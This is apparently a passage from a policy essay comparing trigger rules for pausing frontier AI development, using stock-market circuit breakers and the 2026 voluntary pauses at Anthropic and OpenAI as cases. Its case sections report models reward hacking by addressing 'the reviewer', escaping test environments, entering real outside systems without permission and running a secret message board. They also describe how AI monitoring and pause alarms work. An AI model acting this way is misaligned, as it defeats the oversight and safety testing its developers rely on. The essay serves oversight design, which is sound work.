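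A contingent bond converts only once, but a pause might end when the index falls, which could create a cycle. If the index counts incidents and the pause works, incidents become rarer, the pause ends and incidents become more common again. A rule could avoid this by requiring the developer to show that its safeguards are ready before it resumes deployment, whatever the index reading.

### Which effects carry over to AI

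Test scores avoid the bond's pricing problem. A finished model should answer a set of biology questions equally well whether or not its developer expects a pause, unless it recognizes the test and changes its behavior. Its pretraining loss doesn't depend on whether a pause is expected either. These signals resemble Pennacchi's trigger based on combined value, because the triggered action does not directly change what they measure. If the set of models and tests is fixed, there are no missing or multiple equilibria.

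These problems could return if AI companies' share prices were the signal. Suppose a company is worth $480 billion if it can keep deploying its models and $400 billion if it has to pause, and the threshold is $450 billion. If a fall below the threshold triggers the pause, either expectation is self-fulfilling. Investors who expect a pause value the company at $400 billion, which triggers it, and if they expect no pause, the value stays at $480 billion and no pause occurs. If a rise above the threshold triggers the pause instead, neither expectation comes true.

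Share prices would also be ambiguous well away from the threshold. If investors saw a 50% chance of a pause, the company would be worth $440 billion. It would be worth the same if a pause were impossible but its business prospects had worsened by about 8%. A regulator looking only at the share price could not tell whether investors feared a pause or had received bad news about the company. No developer has yet had to pause under a market trigger, so the size of this effect in AI is unknown.

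Even without prices, developers can change their behavior when they expect a pause. Suppose a company's own tests have put a new model above the danger threshold, the model needs eight more weeks of safety work, and the industry index will probably cross its threshold in five weeks. A trigger based only on the developer signal would already have started the pause, but a dual trigger lets the company release the model until the index also crosses. If the pause covers only new releases, the company has a reason to skip the last three weeks of safety work and release the model before the pause begins.

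If the index counts released models, the expectation of a rush can also be self-fulfilling. Three companies can all finish their safety work if they expect one another to wait. But if each expects the others to release, each will want to release first, and together they push the index over the threshold. This has the same structure as the two-share bond, but takes weeks instead of seconds.

There may have been such a rush in China's stock market in January 2016, when the country introduced a circuit breaker, a rule that halts trading after a large price movement. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies' shares, moved by 5%, and ended for the day if it moved by 7%. On January 4, the rule's first day, the index fell 5% soon after 1 p.m. and reached a 7% loss about six minutes after trading resumed. On January 7, it reached a 7% loss within about two minutes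 of trading resuming, and the whole day's trading lasted less than 15 minutes. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

Traders who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell at once, and China's securities regulator acknowledged a "magnet effect," in which a threshold draws the price towards it. But investors were also worried about weak economic data, a falling currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. On both days, the index fell 5% before trading was first halted, and the main Shanghai index fell by more than 5% on January 11, when the rule was no longer in force. The evidence that traders rushed to sell is therefore strongest for the last two percentage points of each fall, just after the first halt had made it clear how near the second threshold was.

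Developers can't finish and release a model in two minutes, so a rush to release AI models would be slower and easier for a regulator to notice. But an early-warning level just below the pause threshold could set off a rush, as China's first halt did. The simplest remedy is to make the pause cover recent releases as well as new ones. A company that rushed would then gain only a few weeks of sales before it had to withdraw the model. Tightening restrictions gradually as the index rose would also give companies less reason to rush to beat any one threshold.

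Developers may also respond to a limit by changing how they train. Lorica reports Kaplan's argument that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. If a company spends 70% of its training budget on pretraining and 30% on reinforcement learning, a limit that stops further pretraining frees the 70% for other uses, and the company can make this change without falsifying its reported loss.

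This seems the most likely of the three effects, because developers already know how to make large gains from reinforcement learning. An industry index would not prevent it under a dual trigger. Even if a capability index rose as companies shifted their effort, no company would have to pause while its own loss stayed on the permitted side of the limit.

Kaplan also points out that companies could use the time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues call this store of unused progress an overhang. A company could catch up very quickly if the limit ended or if it broke the limit, and a rival might steal the new methods before then. Nearly every way of slowing AI has this problem, including deployment delays, which leave finished models unreleased. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and that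 some limits may never end or may end only gradually.

Limiting a broader input would leave companies fewer ways around the rule. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose restricting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that still works if companies adjust or relabel their activities. Counting everything a company does would be simplest, but it would also restrict safety research and outside access to models, so they try to exempt some of these activities. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict a harmless activity than miss one that speeds up AI. Adding a second trigger condition reverses that priority, because it makes unnecessary pauses less likely but raises the chance of missing a necessary one.

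## Other ways to combine the signals, tried on the pauses of 2026

McDonald's bond requires both signals, but a regulator with a developer signal and an industry index could instead act when either is high, act more strongly when both are, or tolerate less danger from each developer as the index rises. The pauses of 2026 provide four real cases for comparing these rules, though all were voluntary.

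### Five rules for two signals

Let D be the developer signal, with threshold d, and I the industry index, with threshold i. The index excludes that developer. Higher readings mean more danger.

| Rule | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer signal alone | D ≥ d | That developer pauses |
| Both signals | D ≥ d and I ≥ i | That developer pauses |
| Either signal | D ≥ d or I ≥ i | That developer pauses |
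| Two tiers | D ≥ d | That developer restricts its own models |
| | D ≥ d and I ≥ i | Every frontier developer pauses |
| Sliding threshold | D ≥ s − k × I | That developer pauses |

A restriction is milder than a pause. The developer might limit a model to vetted customers, for example, or switch off its riskiest features.

Kyle recommended the either-signal rule for banks. It seldom misses a danger, and a developer would have to keep both signals low to block a pause. But with the error rates in the earlier worked example, it would cause 186 false pauses, compared with 98 for the developer signal alone. It can also stop a developer whose own models and safeguards are sound, just because other companies are in trouble.

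Unlike a dual trigger, the two-tier rule deals with a dangerous developer even if the rest of the industry is safe. But when the index is already high, one developer's false alarm stops everyone.

In the sliding rule, s is the developer's threshold when the index is zero, and k is how far that threshold falls for each point on the index. Suppose the developer signal runs from 0 to 3, the index counts other developers with serious problems, s is 3 and k is 1. The threshold is then 3 if no other developer has a serious problem, 2 if one does and 1 if two do. It should not fall below 1, or a developer with no warning signs would have to pause. The condition can also be written as D + k × I ≥ s, which is a weighted score like the one that outperformed two cut-offs in the worked example.

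AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a similar way to slow development. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. The government would measure capability with something like the Epoch Capabilities Index and adjust the minimums accordingly. The same minimums would apply to every company, so officials could not use them to punish one they disliked.

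The same proposal describes a separate risk limit for each company as the best guess at the ideal system. If a company catches a model misbehaving, the right response is to withdraw that model, which a uniform slowdown does not do. But risk assessments are subjective, and Lifland notes that by December the group thought separate limits were not the right approach for now. A two-tier rule would combine a response for the company with the problem and one for the whole industry.

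### When the index condition always holds

If the index is always above its threshold, the condition "D ≥ d and I ≥ i" holds whenever D ≥ d, so the dual trigger becomes a single trigger. If the index is above its threshold in 99% of reviews, the dual and single triggers can disagree in at most 1% of them.

This could easily happen by accident. An index of the best capability scores so far never falls, so it stays above any threshold it has crossed. The four developers in the earlier comparison all had scores above 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2025. If the index threshold were 145, the industry condition would have been met ever since, and a rule meant to require two signals would in practice depend on only one.

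The other rules would change too. Under the either-signal rule, every developer would have to pause indefinitely. Under the two-tier rule, a breach at any one developer would pause the whole industry. The sliding threshold would stay at its lowest point. A regulator using a capability index would therefore have to keep raising the index's threshold as models improved, and companies could lobby for a higher one each time.

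### Halts for one share and for the whole market

US stock exchanges already have a two-tier system. Some rules halt trading in a single share, and others halt the whole market.

After the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, the exchanges began halting trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Moise (2023), in *Circuit Breakers, Illiquidity, and the COVID-19 Crisis*, reports that this rule caused too many halts in large companies' shares, some of them because of erroneous trades. In 2013 the exchanges began replacing the rule with one that blocks trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below that average. If a quote stays outside the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. According to staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator,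 one aim of the new design was to make pauses less frequent.

Market-wide halts depend on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. A fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The index alone triggers these halts, whereas the two-tier rule for AI would also require a breach by at least one developer. With 500 companies the difference hardly matters, since the index could not fall 7% unless many of their shares fell sharply.

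In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the market fell far enough to cause four halts, all at the 7% level. The previous market-wide halt had been in October 1997, according to Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions*. Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) gives the times:

| Date | Time of halt | S&P 500 at the close |
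|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −5.2% |

The halts did not stop the market from falling, but they were only meant to slow it down. The group concluded that they seemed to have calmed the market without doing harm. The group was not neutral, since its members represented the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, and its advisers came from investment and trading firms. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that share prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed. But trading volume rose and investors bought more of the worst-hit shares, so the study concluded that the halts helped stabilize the market.

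The March 16 halt came one second after the market opened, before most companies in the index had completed their opening auctions, so the index was incomplete when it triggered the halt. An AI index could have the same problem if some developers had not yet submitted results. The group also recommended that a separate organization calculate the S&P 500 independently as a backup, and that more firms take part in yearly tests of the halts. An AI pause rule would need similar precautions, especially if it were rarely used.

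The group opposed lowering the first threshold from 7% to 5% because the industry had run into trouble before with thresholds that were too low. In the US system, the market has to fall another six percentage points after the first halt to reach the next threshold. The gap in China's short-lived system was only two points, which made a rush to sell more likely.

Single-share halts were far more common. Shares in the large-company group reached their lower limits 836 times between January and April 2020, counting each share once per day, compared with 10 times in the previous four months. Not all of these led to a halt. Moise found that prices moved back towards their earlier level after 76% of the halts for large companies and 79% for smaller ones. Moise concludes that a temporary shortage of buyers or sellers caused most of these halts, although the designers had intended them mainly for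 lasting changes in value.

If these count as false alarms, about three quarters of the single-share halts were false. That rate was tolerable because each halt affected one share for five minutes, but it would be much more damaging for a rule that stopped the whole market. This supports using a mild restriction when only one AI developer is in trouble and saving the industry-wide pause for stronger evidence.

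But the two kinds of halt are not independent. Moise found that on days with more halts among S&P 500 companies, a fund that tracks the index had larger sudden price jumps, even after allowing for general market volatility. Halts also made the affected shares more expensive to trade. Restricting one AI developer could similarly affect the industry index if, for instance, its customers moved to rivals and put more strain on those rivals' safeguards.

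### April: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic revealed on April 7 that its unreleased Mythos model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software. The two-tier rule would impose this kind of access restriction on one developer.

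Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's statement that Mythos appeared to be its best-aligned model so far but also the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic explained that a more capable model can do more harm if it fails. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic also published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which includes the model's capacity for secret keeping and opaque reasoning among the abilities relevant to that risk.

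Anthropic also saw warning signs internally. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, reports that the company discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training in February. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, a sign of reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly). In April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the settings in which models practice tasks) for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them. A regulator would have needed access to the company's training records to use this evidence at the time.

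No other developer seems to have announced a comparable ability by then. Axios's July list of alarming disclosures includes none from another company before July 21. One developer therefore seems to have reached the ability before the others.

### July: OpenAI's security breach

OpenAI (2026) disclosed on July 21 that its models had breached Hugging Face during an evaluation. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's response. Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. On August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. These measures applied to training and research, not to customers' use of models already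 on sale.

Another reason besides the breach was that OpenAI had determined on August 7 that its upcoming model Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. In Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company describes the new safeguards as part of a broader tightening of standards as models become more capable.

A technical report that OpenAI released in August showed that the company had missed several earlier signs of models exploiting security flaws and escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The technology site tbreak says the agents had been running a secret message board inside OpenAI's systems for months.

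When OpenAI disclosed the breach, no other developer had reported a similar one. Anthropic reported three incidents on July 30, and Meta reported hacks by its AI in the weeks after OpenAI's breach. The industry signal therefore rose only after the harm at OpenAI.

OpenAI also adopted a small trigger. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. Like the 15-second wait before a single-share halt, this rule allows time to dismiss an error but makes stopping the default. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models.

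### September: Anthropic's temporary changes of pace

Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported on September 1 that Anthropic had also paused some of its work. The company had stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Most of this work had resumed by the time Anthropic described it, but some environments remained on hold until staff could review them or install better monitoring.

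In the three incidents that Anthropic reported on July 30, its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models were being tested without their usual cyber safeguards, and someone outside the company had mistakenly left a test environment connected to the internet. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a further case on August 4. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* says the institute recorded 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and 17 of the actions involved Claude Mythos 5. The institute had deliberately removed the safeguards and allowed internet access for these tests, so the results are weak evidence of how often customers would see such behavior.

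By early September both signals were high, but for connected reasons. Anthropic says that OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted the investigation that uncovered three incidents at Anthropic. OpenAI's breach did not cause those incidents. An index based on reported incidents can therefore rise quickly after one company discloses a problem, even if the underlying danger has not changed.

Anthropic later launched Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access to test it before release. According to eWeek, the company said it was working to expand access. An industry index that relied on the institute's tests would have had no new reading just after a worrying one.

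*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards. Adler welcomed the temporary changes of pace but wanted predictable and verifiable pacing across the industry, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." Each company had decided for itself what to stop and when to restart, so outsiders could not have predicted those decisions.

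### November: a training delay and a hold on releases

On November 30, Amodei announced several separate measures. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November until at least January, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models and that its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." Anthropic had also limited internal use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. Only the hold on releases is a pause in the sense used here.

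*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no specific incident or concern had prompted the training delay. But METR had reported earlier that month that Anthropic's progress had sped up more than the industry's. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes rumors that Anthropic had found a way for AI to defeat encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumors, and some experts thought they were exaggerated.

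Kinniment and colleagues had found in METR's November 20 update that public models were rapidly getting better at AI research. CyberScoop notes that models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies had escaped test environments over the summer, in some cases hacking into real systems. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because, as Ortutay reports, only a few months usually separate the leading US companies, and their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months. But Lifland's modeling suggests that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue.

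Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which shows that a pause need not lower a company's share price and makes share prices an even less reliable signal. The rise isn't good evidence that investors welcome pauses, because the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and the rumors may have affected the price.

### What each rule would have done

To compare the rules, the developer signal needs a scale. One possibility is:

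- 0 if there is no specific warning sign
- 1 if safeguards fall short of the developer's own standard but there has been no incident
- 2 if a model has an ability that the developer considers too dangerous for general release
- 3 if its models have broken into outside systems

This signal covers only evidence that has emerged since the developer's previous pause. The industry index is the number of other developers known to have had a model escape a test environment or enter outside systems without permission in the previous six months. The readings would then be:

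| Date | Developer | Developer signal | Industry index |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic | 2 | 0 |
| July 21 | OpenAI | 3 | 0 |
| Early September | Anthropic | 3 | 2 (OpenAI and Meta) |
| November 30 | Anthropic | 1 | 3 (OpenAI, Google and Meta) |

The next table uses a threshold of 2 for each signal. The sliding threshold starts at 3 and falls by one for each point on the index, but not below 1. An asterisk marks an outcome that could change if one threshold or the sliding rule's starting point moved by one level, or if the index covered the previous three months instead of six.

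| Rule | April | July | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer signal alone | Pause* | Pause | Pause | No pause* |
| Both signals | No pause | No pause | Pause* | No pause* |
| Either signal | Pause* | Pause | Pause | Pause* |
| Two tiers | Anthropic restricts its models* | OpenAI restricts its models | Every developer pauses* | No action* |
| Sliding threshold | No pause* | Pause* | Pause | Pause* |

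This reconstruction covers only four cases, too few to show how often any of the rules would fail. Even a rule that was wrong half the time would get four independent cases right one time in 16. The right answer in April and November is also unclear, because nobody knows what would have happened without the restrictions. All four cases were voluntary, and none involved a developer that ignored a danger and carried on, so they can't show how many pauses were missed.

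The sample also leaves out a compulsory stop. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's models, and Gizmodo reports that Anthropic had to disable both. The company says the government did not specify its national security concern, so there is no way to tell what either signal would have shown.

Twelve of the 20 outcomes depend on the thresholds or the look-back period. The November results are the least certain. If the developer signal had the same six-month look-back as the index, Anthropic's July incidents would still have counted, and every rule would have triggered at least a pause. If the index had a three-month look-back, most of the summer's incidents would not have counted, and perhaps no rule would have triggered even a pause.

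The dual trigger's failure to pause anyone in April or on July 21 depends much less on the index threshold. The index was at zero on both dates, so any threshold above zero would have blocked a pause. With a threshold of 1, OpenAI would have had to pause on July 30, when Anthropic reported its incidents. With a threshold of 2, the pause would have come only after Meta reported its own.

The dual trigger would have stopped Anthropic in September partly because OpenAI had disclosed first. If Anthropic had discovered and reported its incidents before anyone else, the index would have been at zero and Anthropic could have continued. The outcome would have depended on the order in which companies found their problems, which has little to do with how dangerous their models were.

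The either-signal rule would have paused somebody every time, but it would also have paused developers regardless of their own safeguards. From July 30, when both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, the index for every other developer would have been at least 2, so all of them would have had to pause until late January 2027 at the earliest.

The two-tier rule would have restricted Anthropic in April and OpenAI in July without stopping anyone else, which seems reasonable given what was known. The industry-wide pause it would have imposed in September is more debatable. Amodei's view that every developer should treat OpenAI's breach as its own would justify a general pause. But Anthropic's incidents happened in tests without the usual safeguards, so a developer that had to stop selling its models because of them could fairly complain.

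The sliding rule would have let Anthropic release Mythos Preview in April, because the developer reading was 2 and the threshold was 3 while the index was at zero. If the threshold had started at 2, the rule would have required a pause. In November it would have required one because other developers' incidents had lowered the threshold to 1, so weak safeguards alone were enough to trigger it. Anthropic did hold back releases that month, but it did so because of its own classifiers. The law Amodei proposed would not need an industry condition either. Ortutay reports that it would block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

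The warning signs at OpenAI before the breach are a harder test. If the escapes from test environments counted as a developer reading of 2, the developer signal alone, the either-signal rule and the two-tier rule would have required action weeks before OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face. The dual trigger and the sliding rule with its threshold at 3 would not have. But OpenAI overlooked those signs, so even the rules that needed only one signal would have depended on somebody noticing it.
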